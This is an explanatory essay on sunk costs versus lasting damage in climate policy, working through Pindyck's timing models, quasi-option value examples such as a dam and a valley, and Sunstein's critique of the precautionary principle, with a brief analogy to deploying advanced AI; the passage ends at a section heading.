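# Irreversible harm and irreversible cost in climate policy, and what the debate implies for AI

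## Two kinds of irreversible choice

A government can order the owner of a coal-fired power plant to close it now, or it can let the plant run for ten more years and decide then, when climate scientists will know more about the harm that carbon dioxide does. Either decision may turn out to be a mistake that the government cannot fully repair. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s. They call a choice irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it costs much more than making it did.

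Suppose the government closes the plant and the science then turns out to be reassuring. The boilers and turbines have been scrapped with years of use left. The owner has lost the profits, customers have paid for replacement electricity, and some workers have not found jobs as good. Reversing the policy in year ten would bring back little of this. Suppose instead that the government waits and the science turns out to be worrying. It closes the plant in year ten and the emissions stop that day, but most of the carbon dioxide from those ten years is still in the air and keeps warming the planet.

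Investment irreversibility means that money or effort put into a policy or equipment cannot be recovered if it proves unnecessary. Environmental irreversibility means that later policy cannot remove damage or accumulated pollution within the time that matters. The economist Robert Pindyck explains in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) that the first is a reason to wait before adopting a policy and the second is a reason to act early. Environmental policies can impose sunk costs, which nobody can recover once they are paid, by requiring power companies to install scrubbers (devices that clean exhaust gas) or firms to replace working machines with more fuel-efficient ones. An analysis that ignores the chance to wait before paying such costs will favour action too readily. Early action also has what Pindyck calls a sunk benefit, because it avoids lasting damage that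 later action could not repair. Leaving this benefit out makes an analysis favour delay too readily. Whether the sunk costs or the sunk benefits are larger depends on the numbers in each case.

Germany provides a real figure for the investment side. The European Commission has approved a German plan to pay the energy company LEAG up to €1.75 billion to close its lignite (brown coal) plants in eastern Germany early, according to Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures*. The closures are scheduled for 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the money covers the fixed additional costs of early closure, including support for employees moving to new work, and forgone profits under an agreed formula. The payment is only a rough guide to what society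 loses, because some of LEAG's forgone profit will go to other electricity producers, and the payment itself transfers money from taxpayers to a company rather than using up resources.

### Pollution that accumulates

Whether waiting leaves lasting damage depends first on the pollutant. Traffic noise is a flow pollutant. It stops when the traffic stops, so a city that waited ten years to close a road has no accumulated noise to deal with. Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, so its harm depends on the accumulated amount, not just on this year's emissions. *What is meant by ‘stock’ and ‘flow’?*, an explainer from the London School of Economics, uses the usual comparison to a bathtub. The taps are human emissions, the water is the gas already in the atmosphere, and the slow drain is the oceans and plants that remove some of it. The level rises as long as more comes in than drains away, even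 if the taps have been turned down a little.

Abatement is any reduction of emissions below what they would otherwise have been, such as closing a coal plant or running it for fewer hours. It slows the buildup of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere but does not remove the gases already there.

Pindyck gives a consensus estimate that about 0.5% of the stock of greenhouse gases leaves the atmosphere each year. He treats 2% as too high for those gases but too low for acid in lakes, which clears faster. If a large plant emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year (an invented but ordinary figure), then at a removal rate of 0.5%, ten more years of operation leave about 49 million tonnes in the air on the day it closes and about 38 million tonnes fifty years later. At 2%, about 17 million tonnes would remain after those fifty years. A single constant rate is a simplification (later in the same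 paper Pindyck sets the rate to zero, as a reasonable approximation for greenhouse gases), but it shows why the length of the delay matters more for some pollutants than for others.

One plant adds very little to the world's stock of greenhouse gas, but here it represents a policy that covers hundreds of plants, where both the capital at risk and the accumulated gas are large.

### How economists put the two errors on one scale

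The simplest tool is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose closing the plant costs €1 billion, and the damage it avoids is equally likely to be worth €3 billion or €0.2 billion. The expected benefit is €1.6 billion, which exceeds the cost by €0.6 billion, so a conventional cost-benefit analysis would recommend closure.

Pindyck objects that this method ignores uncertainty about the costs and benefits, the irreversibility of some of them, and the government's usual ability to delay its decision. In the example, there is an even chance that the government will have spent €1 billion to avoid €0.2 billion of damage. It might have avoided that loss by finding out first, but the plant would have kept emitting in the meantime. The government therefore needs to compare closing the plant now, closing it in ten years if the damage turns out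 to be high, and never closing it. This comparison includes quasi-option value, the extra value of a choice that keeps alternatives open while better information is on its way.

What the government expects to learn also matters. Pindyck separates ecological uncertainty, about how emissions change the atmosphere and the temperature, from economic uncertainty, about what a given change will cost people. Ten years of better climate science may greatly reduce the ecological uncertainty, but it may not reveal how farmers will adapt or how a hotter summer will affect output in 2080. A government that waits for the science may therefore still face much of its original uncertainty.

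The comparison also depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analyst reduces future costs and benefits when comparing them with present ones. A loss of €1 billion a hundred years from now counts as about €370 million today at a rate of 1%, and as about €20 million at 4%, the rate in Pindyck's examples. Much of the irreversible cost of closing a plant comes early, while the irreversible damage from its carbon dioxide is spread over centuries. A higher rate therefore shrinks the damage far more than the cost and strengthens the case for waiting. This is why the best-known dispute in climate economics is about the discount rate.

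The government could also leave the decision to the owner and set a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide imposed through a tax or a market in emission permits. At €50 a tonne, the invented plant would owe €250 million a year, and the owner would close it if it earned less than that. Irreversibility can come from the investments that follow a policy as much as from the policy itself. A carbon price looks easier to reverse than a closure order because a parliament can lower it the next year, but an owner who has already scrapped the boiler in response does not get it back.

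Economists compare many such policies at once using integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a simplified model of the climate. In the versions that weigh costs against benefits, the modeller enters a policy, such as a path of carbon prices. The program then calculates the emissions, the resulting stock of gas, the warming, the damage and the cost of abatement for each year, and discounts the damage and costs to the present. The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, distinguishes these cost-benefit models from a class that has more detail on energy and land use and is used mainly to study how the economy, technology and the climate develop together. Cost-benefit models also provide estimates of the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from emitting one more tonne.

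### Irreversible for how long?

Very little is strictly irreversible. The oceans and rocks will eventually take up most of the carbon dioxide, and a country can build another coal plant if it has enough money. In practice, "irreversible" always means that something can't be undone within a certain time and at a certain cost.

Climate scientists define irreversibility relative to a time scale, but not always the same one. The IPCC's fifth assessment, as quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014), calls a change irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes significantly longer than the change took to happen. Most climate change from carbon dioxide meets this definition because the gas stays in the atmosphere for so long. The glossary of the sixth assessment instead compares the recovery time with "the time scale of interest", which leaves room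 for judgement. The carbon dioxide from ten more years of coal is irreversible for anyone planning for this century, but reversible on the time scales geologists study. Both definitions count only natural recovery, whereas a government would also want to know whether some future machine could remove the gas at a tolerable price.

On the investment side, the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan shows what it can cost to reverse a planned closure. The plant was due to retire in May 2025, after more than sixty years, but the US Energy Department used emergency powers to keep it running. This had cost about $259 million, according to CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026) reports that this is the net cost through June 2026, after $239 million in revenue from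 the regional electricity market. A federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the department had exceeded its authority, but in November the department issued a new order, which keeps the plant available until February 2027. A government can therefore halt a closure for some hundreds of millions of dollars while the machinery and staff are still in place, but once the owner has demolished the plant, reversing the closure means paying for a new one.

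The loss from an unnecessary closure also depends on the age of the plant. Closing a five-year-old plant wastes decades of service, much more than closing one that is over sixty, which the owner would soon have had to replace or rebuild anyway. A timetable announced years ahead, like the German one, should reduce the loss further, because it gives the owner time to stop investing in equipment that will not pay for itself.

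Pindyck allows for such cases by letting the government recover a fraction of the policy's cost when it reverses course, which is possible if part of the cost is a stream of yearly payments that can stop. He adds that firms and households who expect a reversal would probably put off some of their investments, making the recoverable fraction larger. But investments that people put off do not cut emissions in the meantime. If everybody expects a policy to be temporary, less capital is wasted if it proves unnecessary, but the policy is probably also less effective if it turns out to be needed.

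### Five decades of work, and the question about AI

The theory dates from 1974. According to a reading list from The Maxwell School at Syracuse University, Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that irreversible conversion of a natural amenity to other uses should go more slowly when its future value is uncertain. In the same year Claude Henry published a paper on investment under uncertainty with the subtitle "The Irreversibility Effect". In 1992 Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger used a model with two decision dates to study cuts in greenhouse gases, and found that under some conditions it may be better to wait for more information. Kolstad, Pindyck and others also built models of environmental policy under uncertainty and irreversibility during the 1990s. The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British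 government, argued in 2006 for strong early cuts and started the dispute over discounting. From about 2011 economists and financial analysts turned to stranded assets, which are equipment or reserves that lose their value before the end of their expected life because policy, technology or demand has changed. Around the same time others worked on directed technical change, the theory that prices, market size and existing knowledge determine which technologies innovators improve. Economic models of AI regulation followed from 2023, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, studied how faster technological development changes the chance that a civilisation-ending catastrophe ever happens.

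The question is similar for advanced AI. A company or government that deploys a powerful system may be unable to recall it, because copies have spread or because people have come to depend on it. One that holds back may permanently lose benefits or its position relative to rivals. It is still an open question how much weight each of these losses deserves, and whether the reasoning about coal plants applies to AI at all. Comparisons of the two fields include one by Wiener and Rowell (2025) in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, which looks to climate policy for lessons, and a 2026 essay in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

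## Quasi-option value and its limits

A government that decides by expected value alone, as in the first calculation for the coal plant, will approve too many irreversible projects. Arrow and Fisher showed this, and Henry (1974) reached the same result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Arrow and Fisher's example was a virgin redwood forest that could be kept for recreation or opened to clear-cut logging. Henry's was a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. In both cases, an expected-value calculation leaves out the quasi-option value of the untouched forest, which comes from the chance to learn more before deciding.

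The argument has four premises: the outcome is uncertain, one of the choices is irreversible, better information arrives before the next choice, and whoever makes that choice can act on the information.

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, illustrate the uncertainty with a wild relative of maize found in a Mexican mountain area slated for development. Unlike farmed maize, it grows back every year. By an estimate they call "highly conjectural", a successful hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and soil preparation. No cost-benefit analysis of the area could have included that figure before the plant was found.

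Geothermal development in Yellowstone National Park is an example of irreversibility. A power company could generate electricity from the hot water underground, but the loss of pressure would eventually stop the geysers, and no technology could bring them back. If the park is preserved, both uses remain available, because Congress can still repeal the protection later and let the power company in.

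Information has to arrive in time to be of use. According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. The case for delay also assumes that decision-makers can act on what they learn, which is easy to overlook. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses a US court ruling in which Judge Stephen Breyer worried that officials who start a project before studying its environmental effects will be reluctant to tear it down, whatever the study finds.

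### A dam in a valley

The standard illustration is a hydroelectric dam that would flood a valley. The figures here are invented and give present values in millions of euros. A dam built now is worth 100 after construction costs. A dam built in ten years is worth 80, because the country goes without its electricity for a decade. The valley may contain plants of great medical value, which would make keeping it worth 150, or nothing special, which would make keeping it worth 0. The two possibilities are equally likely, and a botanical survey will show which is true within ten years. For simplicity, the valley yields nothing in the meantime.

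| Plan | Valuable plants | Nothing special | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Never build | 150 | 0 | 75 |
| Build in ten years regardless | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wait for the survey, then decide | 150 | 80 | 115 |

A government that compares only building now with never building will build now, because 100 exceeds 75. It will also build now if it considers waiting but ignores the survey, because 100 exceeds 80. Waiting is the best option only if the government plans to use the survey, which raises the value of waiting to 115.

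Fisher and Krutilla take their formal definition from the economist Michael Hanemann. Let 0 stand for leaving the valley alone in the first decade and 1 for building the dam. Let V̂ be the expected value of a first step if the government will use the later information, and V\* its expected value if the government fixes its whole plan today. For the untouched valley:

V̂(0) = b + E[max(P, D)]

V\*(0) = b + max(E[P], E[D])

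Here b is what the valley yields in the first decade, P is the later value of keeping it, D is the later value of building the dam at that point, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. The quasi-option value is the gain from planning to use the information after the flexible step, minus the same gain after the irreversible step:

QOV = [V̂(0) − V\*(0)] − [V̂(1) − V\*(1)]

Once the dam is built, there is nothing left to decide, so the second bracket is zero. In the example, the quasi-option value is 115 − 80 = 35. For the dam, it cannot be negative, because choosing the better option in each case cannot do worse on average than choosing one option for all cases. Fisher and Krutilla also describe it as a subsidy. If someone paid the forgetful government 35 to leave the valley alone, it would compare 115 for the valley with 100 for the dam and correctly leave the valley alone.

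None of this depends on risk aversion, the willingness to give up some average value in exchange for certainty, because the table uses plain averages. Waiting is the riskier plan, since it yields either 150 or 80 while building now yields 100 for sure, so a very cautious government might build now. An older idea of option value, which goes back to a 1964 article by Burton Weisbrod, did depend on risk aversion. Economists came to treat it as a premium that cautious people would pay to be sure they could visit a wilderness later. Fisher and Krutilla point out that this premium can be negative, because preservation has its own risks, such as floods and power failures.

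The survey also has to be likely enough to give a clear answer. If it might be inconclusive, and the government would then build in year ten, waiting is worth 80 plus 35 times the probability of a clear answer. Waiting is better than building now only if that probability is above 57%.

### Adding the value once

A positive quasi-option value does not by itself mean that the government should wait. Suppose the electricity from the first ten years is worth 30 more than in the table, so that building now is worth 130. The survey would still add 35 to the value of an untouched valley, but waiting would be worth only 115, so the government should build.

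In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) gives a rule for building now: the net present value of the project must exceed the sum of the quasi-option value and a "simple option value". The net present value is the value of building now minus the value of never building, or 25 with the original numbers. The quasi-option value is 35. The simple option value is 5, which is what the government gains from being able to build later even if it learns nothing (80 instead of 75). Since 25 is less than the sum of 40, the government should wait. Waiting is worth 15 more than building now, which is the difference between 115 and 100 in the table.

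An analyst can therefore easily count the same benefit twice. The figure of 115 already includes the 35, because it comes from a full dynamic calculation, which works out the best later decision for each possible survey result and then averages. An analyst who adds another 35 because "flexibility has a value" gets 150, and would then wrongly reject the dam worth 130. The correction belongs only in an analysis that leaves out learning. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) quotes the economist Favereau, who saw a paradox in this: "If the agent can compute it, then he does not need it."

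Analysts can also mean different things by "option value". Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied investment by firms, defined it as the value that the chance to wait and learn adds to the best now-or-never choice. This value is 15 in the original example and zero when the dam is worth 130, while the quasi-option value is 35 in both cases. Traeger considers the Dixit–Pindyck figure simpler as a decision rule, since waiting is always the better choice when it is positive. Quasi-option value is more useful for seeing how much of the gain comes from learning.

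### Why climate policy is harder than the dam

For the dam, both kinds of irreversibility favour waiting, because a government that builds too soon can recover neither the valley nor its money. In climate policy, as with the coal plant, irreversible harm favours acting early and irreversible cost favours waiting. Ha-Duong's explanation is that leaving the valley alone costs nothing up front, whereas preserving the climate requires investing in new power stations, vehicles and furnaces. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, note that most earlier studies had examined only one irreversibility at a time.

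Fisher and Krutilla thought that irreversible investment rarely mattered much to society. A firm that builds too large a factory cannot recover its money, but the loss is usually negligible for the economy as a whole. This view is reasonable for one factory or dam, but much less so for a policy that replaces a large part of a country's energy system.

The general formula still applies, but its second bracket is no longer zero, because a choice remains after either first step. In Ha-Duong's example, the government first chooses between early emissions cuts and business as usual. In 2020 it chooses between two ceilings for carbon dioxide in the air, 450 and 550 parts per million. By then it knows whether climate damage is high or low, but this knowledge has value only if it could change the choice of ceiling.

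Suppose twenty years of business as usual have made the lower ceiling unaffordable even if the damage turns out to be high. A government that delayed can't then act on the information, so the quasi-option value favours early cuts. In the opposite case, a government that cut early has already paid for so much of the transition that it would go on to the lower ceiling even if the damage turned out to be low. The information would not change its decision, and the quasi-option value favours delay. Between these extremes the sign depends on the numbers, which Pindyck's model and the later climate models are meant to estimate.

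"Keep your options open" is therefore poor advice on climate unless it comes with an estimate of which options each path closes and at what cost.

### When better information favours the irreversible step

Even with only one kind of irreversibility, the result is less general than the dam example suggests. Fisher and Krutilla assume that benefits are linear in the area developed, so the choice is between developing all of the land and none of it. They report Hanemann's finding that the result need not hold when a government can develop any fraction of the land and benefits are not linear. It does hold if the land divides into separate plots, each with linear benefits that do not depend on what happens on neighboring plots. They find the division into plots plausible but are less sure that the benefits are independent, since clearing one part of a forest often affects the rest.

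Larry Epstein gave a more general test in 1980. It is based on how much a little more development today raises or lowers the best value the government can reach later, and how this amount changes with the government's beliefs. Better information spreads those beliefs out, for example by moving the government from 50% to near 0% or near 100%. If the amount, plotted against the probability, forms a concave curve (shaped like a hill), spreading the beliefs lowers its average, and better information calls for less development now. If the curve is convex (shaped like a bowl), better information calls for more. If the curve is concave in some places and convex in others, the test is inconclusive and the effect has to be calculated directly.

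An invented example shows how the usual result can reverse. A government can leave a forest wild, which is worth 10 whatever happens, or clear it for farming. Wheat is worth 14 if the future climate is dry and 2 if it is wet, and rice is the reverse. The two climates are equally likely, and clearing the forest now rather than later earns an extra 1 from a first harvest. If no forecast is coming, either crop is worth 8 on average, so clearing now is worth 9 and the government should keep the forest. If a reliable forecast will arrive before planting, the government can choose the right crop, so clearing now is worth 15 and clearing later is worth 14. The government should then clear the forest at once, because it is going to get better information.

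Without a forecast, the government would never know which crop to plant, so the forest was valuable as a safe fallback. Once a forecast is on its way, that fallback is no longer needed. The forecast adds 4 to the value of the untouched forest and 6 to the value of the cleared land, so the quasi-option value of preservation is −2. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, states that better information favours flexibility if the value of that information increases with the degree of flexibility, which is consistent with this example. Epstein's theorem gives a sufficient condition for the usual result, so the result can hold where the condition fails, and according to the paper it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. One clear exception is a society that strongly dislikes uneven benefits over time.

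### When only development gives the answer

The botanists in the dam example can do their survey without flooding any land. Fisher and Krutilla stress the importance of this assumption that people can learn without developing. They find it plausible for rare species, because a researcher who wants to know whether a plant has medical uses needs its habitat intact. But some questions can be answered only by going ahead with development. Economists call this dependent learning, and Anthony Fisher and Hanemann wrote in 1987 that it obviously strengthens the case for some development.

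Suppose a survey cannot settle what the valley is worth, and the only way to find out is to flood a small side valley worth 5. Waiting without the experiment is worth 80, as before. Waiting with the experiment is worth 115 − 5 = 110, which is more than the 100 from building the whole dam. The government should therefore destroy the side valley, even though there is an even chance that it will regret the loss. The experiment's small scale matters because building the whole dam would also reveal what the valley is worth, but too late for the government to use the answer.

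An experiment of this kind has to be small, separate from the rest and quick to give results. Fisher and Krutilla doubt that the atmosphere meets these conditions. Nobody can pollute one part of it in isolation to see what happens, and scientists may be able to work out the effect of carbon dioxide from basic physics without an experiment. Their example of slow results is chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-damaging gases once common in refrigerators. Much of the gas escapes only after the refrigerator has been scrapped, and the resulting skin cancers appear later still, so by the time researchers can measure the harm, past use of the gases will already have made years of further damage inevitable.

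Ha-Duong considers whether cutting emissions would slow climate science by making the warming signal harder to detect, and expects the effect to be small. Even the most extreme proposals of the time would have lowered the carbon dioxide concentration in 2020 by only 12 parts per million, out of a projected rise of about 120 since pre-industrial times. Emission controls would also produce knowledge about technologies and institutions. Dependent learning can therefore favour either side in climate policy. It matters at least as much for AI, where some of the relevant evidence may come only from use.

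### Sunstein and the precautionary principle

All of this treats irreversible harm as a loss of flexibility, which an analyst can in principle price. Sunstein argues that environmentalists often mean something else as well. When a species of tiger dies out, people lose something unique, and they do not regard money as the same kind of thing. He calls such losses incommensurable. People who love a wild river will still pay only so much to protect it, and governments still have to make trade-offs, so incommensurable losses are not infinitely bad. But no one should take a money figure used in such a decision to mean that the money replaces the river. In Sunstein's view, lost flexibility fits climate change best, and irreplaceable loss fits extinction best. He admits that a government cannot use the second idea to work out how much to spend.

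The precautionary principle draws on both ideas. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not an acceptable reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The United Nations climate convention has a similar clause.

Sunstein's main criticism is that every option may cause irreversible harm. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks, and it cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions. A principle that forbids any step with a risk of irreversible harm could therefore forbid both adopting a policy and not adopting it. He cites American courts, which would not block a logging road on environmental grounds if the road was needed to remove diseased trees before the infection spread. Irreversibility alone also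 doesn't justify precautions, since even a trivial loss, such as that of a wisdom tooth, can be irreversible.

This criticism is strongest against versions of the principle that prohibit risky action outright. The Rio wording rules out only one excuse for delay, and it requires measures to be cost-effective. But the difficult question is then which measures are cost-effective, and answering it requires counting sunk costs as well as lasting damage.

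Judge Richard Posner argues that modest emissions cuts now buy an option to slow or stop global warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein accepts this but objects that Posner leaves out the irreversible costs of the cuts themselves. Ha-Duong describes the same conflict between irreversible harm and irreversible cost. Sunstein still concludes that the likely losses from climate change justify greater investment in reducing emissions, so he disagrees with Posner much more about method than about policy.

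The legal scholar David Dana defends the principle on different grounds. He argues that governments are short-sighted, give in to interest groups and make predictable errors of judgement. A rule that leans towards protecting the environment can correct for this, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Sunstein answers that any such commitment may create new problems, including environmental ones, that would justify a commitment in the other direction. That is generally true, but Dana's argument may still hold where the errors are mostly in one direction, for instance where today's polluters can lobby and the people who will suffer in 2080 cannot.

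Dana's defence also casts doubt on the fourth premise of Arrow and Fisher's argument. In the dam example, waiting is worth 115 only if the government will spare the valley when the survey finds valuable plants. If the construction industry would get its dam in year ten whatever the botanists found, waiting is worth 80, and the quasi-option value is zero. A law that protects the valley permanently is worth 75, only 5 less, and would be better if the odds of finding valuable plants were slightly higher. Such a law gives up flexibility on purpose, because nobody expects the later government to use it well.

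## A worked model of sunk costs and lasting damage

Pindyck built a two-period model for weighing sunk costs against lasting damage that is simple enough to work through by hand. In it, a government can either adopt a policy today that permanently ends a country's emissions, or wait until a fixed date T, learn how harmful the pollution is, and then decide.

The stock of pollution, M, grows with yearly emissions, E, and shrinks as the pollutant decays:

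dM/dt = βE − δM

β is the share of emissions that enters the stock (all of them in this example), and δ is the decay rate, the share of the stock that disappears each year. Every ton in the stock does damage worth θ a year, so the damage in any year is θM. A ton emitted today keeps doing damage as it decays, and at a discount rate of r its lifetime damage is worth θ/(r + δ) today. The policy cuts emissions from their present level, E0, to zero at a sunk cost of K.

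In Pindyck's example, K is $2 billion, the discount rate is 4%, the decay rate is 2% and emissions are 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the stock now causes $20 of damage a year, which comes to $333 over its lifetime. In ten years the annual damage per ton will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and stay there. The example is only an illustration, since a single large coal plant emits many times more than 300,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year.

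An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares acting now with never acting. Emissions that continued forever would do damage worth βE0θ/(r(r + δ)), or $2.5 billion. The policy costs $2 billion, so by this analysis acting now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion.

### What waiting saves and what it costs

A government that waits will adopt the policy in year ten only if damage has risen to $30, because at that date the policy pays for itself only above $16. Pindyck compares the opportunity cost of acting now, FC, with the opportunity benefit, FB:

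FC = K(1 − ½e^(−rT))

FB = [βE0θ₀/(r(r + δ))](1 − e^(−rT)) + ½[βE0θ_L/(r(r + δ))]e^(−rT)

Here θ₀ is today's damage of $20, θ_L is the low outcome of $10, and e^(−rT) is the value today of a dollar in year ten, about 67 cents.

If the government acts now, it spends $2 billion for certain. If it waits, there is an even chance that it will have to spend the money ten years later, so the expected cost is $0.67 billion in today's terms. The difference, FC, is $1.330 billion. The benefit of acting now, FB, is the damage avoided. Ten more years of emissions would do $0.824 billion of damage. If damage then turns out to be low, the government will let the emissions continue, which adds an expected $0.419 billion. FB is therefore $1.243 billion, which is less than FC, so waiting is better by $87 million.

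Valuing each plan against never acting gives the same answer. Acting now is worth $0.5 billion. Waiting gives an even chance of a policy worth $1.75 billion in year ten, and that chance is worth about $0.587 billion today.

The margin is thin, and a slower decay rate reverses the result. If the pollutant decays by 1% a year instead of 2%, FC stays at $1.330 billion but FB rises to $1.492 billion, so the government should act now. Acting now becomes the better choice once the decay rate falls below about 1.6%. At 0.5%, the rate Pindyck gives as the consensus for greenhouse gases, acting now is worth about $0.33 billion more than waiting. But this cannot settle the question for the climate, because the cost of the policy is invented. Even with a decay rate of 0.5%, waiting is better if the policy costs more than about $2.5 billion.

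The discount rate matters just as much. At 3% instead of 4%, with the original decay rate, the policy would break even in year ten at a damage of only $10. The government would have no reason to reject the policy whatever it learned by then, so there would be no point in waiting for the information.

### The good news principle

If damage in year ten will instead be either $0 or $40, the uncertainty is greater but the average is still $20. The advantage of waiting rises from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion, even though the bad outcome is worse. Waiting is then better even at 1% decay, by $0.341 billion. With the average fixed, only the outcome in which the pollution does little harm affects the value of waiting. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", adapting a "bad news principle" that the economist Ben Bernanke proposed for business investment in 1983.

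The reason is that the two plans differ so little when damage turns out to be high. The policy is then in force after year ten under either plan, so the plans differ only by ten years' worth of extra tons. The expected harm from those tons depends on average damage, which has not changed. If damage turns out to be low, the government that acted early has paid for a policy it did not need. At $10 the policy prevents $1.25 billion of later damage, so in year ten the government regrets a loss of $0.75 billion. At $0 it regrets the whole $2 billion.

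The principle holds only if the average stays the same. If the bad outcome gets worse and the good one doesn't get better, so that damage will be $10 or $40, the average rises to $25 and acting now is better by about $65 million. A more severe worst case therefore favors acting now, unless a better best case offsets it.

Damage also has to be proportional to whatever is uncertain. It is here, because the uncertain quantity is θ, the damage per ton. If the government were instead unsure how much pollution would be in the air, and damage rose with the square of that amount, a wider spread of possible amounts would raise average damage even if the average amount stayed the same.

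Finally, the model contains no catastrophe. The only harm from waiting is some extra emissions, which slowly decay, and a policy adopted in year ten works as well as one adopted today. Suppose that, in the high-damage case, waiting ten years also caused a one-off loss that acting early would have prevented. In the original example, a loss of about $260 million in year ten, roughly an eighth of the policy's cost, would make acting now the better choice.

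Pindyck does not treat the example as advice to wait on climate change. In his slides *What We Know and Don't Know About Climate Change* (2023), he answers "No" to the question of whether governments should wait until they know more before imposing costly policies. He points to the insurance value of early action and says that the chance of a catastrophic outcome is what matters for policy.

### If the government can get some of its money back

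So far the model has assumed that the government loses the whole $2 billion if it acts and the news is good. Pindyck next lets it reverse the policy in year ten and recover a share φ of the cost. Reversing means letting emissions resume, which at $10 a ton does $1.25 billion of damage, so it makes sense only if the government recovers more than 62.5% of the cost. Below this share, being able to reverse adds no value in the original example, and waiting is still the better choice.

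If the government can recover 90%, the opportunity cost of acting now becomes

FC = K[1 − ½(1 + φ)e^(−rT)]

or $0.726 billion. The benefit falls too, to $0.824 billion, because emissions now resume after good news under either plan. Acting now wins by $0.098 billion. The switch from waiting to acting comes when the government can recover about 75%.

That requirement is demanding for a policy that scraps boilers, but less so for one that makes power companies pay extra for low-sulphur coal.

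The table shows the main cases in billions of dollars.

| Case | Cost of acting now (FC) | Benefit of acting now (FB) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Decay of 1% | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act, by 0.162 |
| Damage of $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |
| Damage of $0 or $40, decay of 1% | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait, by 0.341 |
| 90% of the cost recoverable | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act, by 0.098 |

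When 90% of the cost is recoverable, widening the possible damage to $0 or $40 does not change the comparison between the plans. Emissions continue after good news under either plan, so the exact size of the low figure no longer matters.

### Smaller cuts

Ending all emissions at once is an extreme policy. The first cuts are usually cheap and the last ones expensive, so Pindyck also makes the cost rise faster than the size of the cut. The first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate permanently, and eliminating all 300,000 costs $3 billion. If the government acts now, it should cut 108,333 tons, for a net gain of $0.234 billion. If it waits, it should cut only 4,167 tons after good news but 212,500 after bad news. Waiting is worth $0.068 billion more than acting now, because the government can use the news to decide how much to cut as well as whether to cut. If the first ton costs only $1,000, larger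 cuts are worthwhile whatever the news, and acting now is worth $0.076 billion more than waiting.

This version still allows only one round of cuts. Suppose instead that the government could make the cheapest cuts now and decide about the rest in year ten, and that splitting the work added no cost. With a first-ton cost of $4,000, Pindyck's other figures then imply that it should cut about 56,000 tons immediately, roughly half of what it would cut if it had to do everything today. A permanent cut of one ton a year prevents an expected $8,333 of damage, but the chance of good news makes it worth waiting on any cut that costs more than about $6,200. Splitting the cuts this way is better than either making them all now or postponing the whole programme.

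Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, studied gradual cuts directly, using somewhat different cost assumptions. In his simulation, a government that faces no uncertainty immediately cuts emissions from 300,000 tons a year to about 70,000, then keeps cutting towards zero as damage grows. The more uncertain the future damage, the smaller the first cut. Uncertainty therefore still favours some delay when the government can move in small steps, if it can't recover the cost of each step.

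### A government that can act at any time

Real governments do not have to choose between today and one date ten years away. In the continuous-time version of the model, the 1998 paper lets damage per ton move up and down at random every day, by a percentage that does not depend on its level. The government watches this figure and acts when it reaches a trigger, θ*. If damage has no upward or downward trend, the trigger is

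θ* = [γ/(γ − 1)] × r(r + δ)K/(βE0), with γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

The part after the multiplication sign is the ordinary cost-benefit threshold, $16 with the original numbers. The part before the sign corrects for uncertainty. σ is the volatility of damage, its typical random movement in a year. At a volatility of 20%, γ is 2 and the trigger is $32, so the government should wait until the expected benefits are twice the cost. At 40%, the trigger is about $60.

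With damage at $20, the government should therefore wait, and in this model a slower decay rate does not reverse that answer. Even if the pollutant never decayed, the trigger would be a little over $21. According to Pindyck, this is because the government commits to the full sunk cost when it acts, whereas waiting a little longer adds only a little pollution. In the two-period model, by contrast, delay always meant ten more years of emissions. The case for waiting is weaker if damage is expected to rise. If damage grows by 1% a year on average, the trigger falls from $32 to about $25.

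These results assume that the government can recover nothing. Pindyck thinks environmental policies are often hard to reverse and gives the American Clean Air Act as an example, but he accepts that complete irreversibility may be an extreme assumption.

His 2001 paper treats both the damage per ton and the stock of pollution as uncertain, with damage rising as the square of the stock. Its formula for the trigger is wrong. Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, trace this to a subtle error in the derivation and show how to solve such problems numerically. The $32 trigger doesn't depend on the faulty formula. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, which responds to the published version of the 1998 paper, rejects that paper's solution for squared damage but proves the one for proportional damage.

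### When more uncertainty calls for immediate cuts

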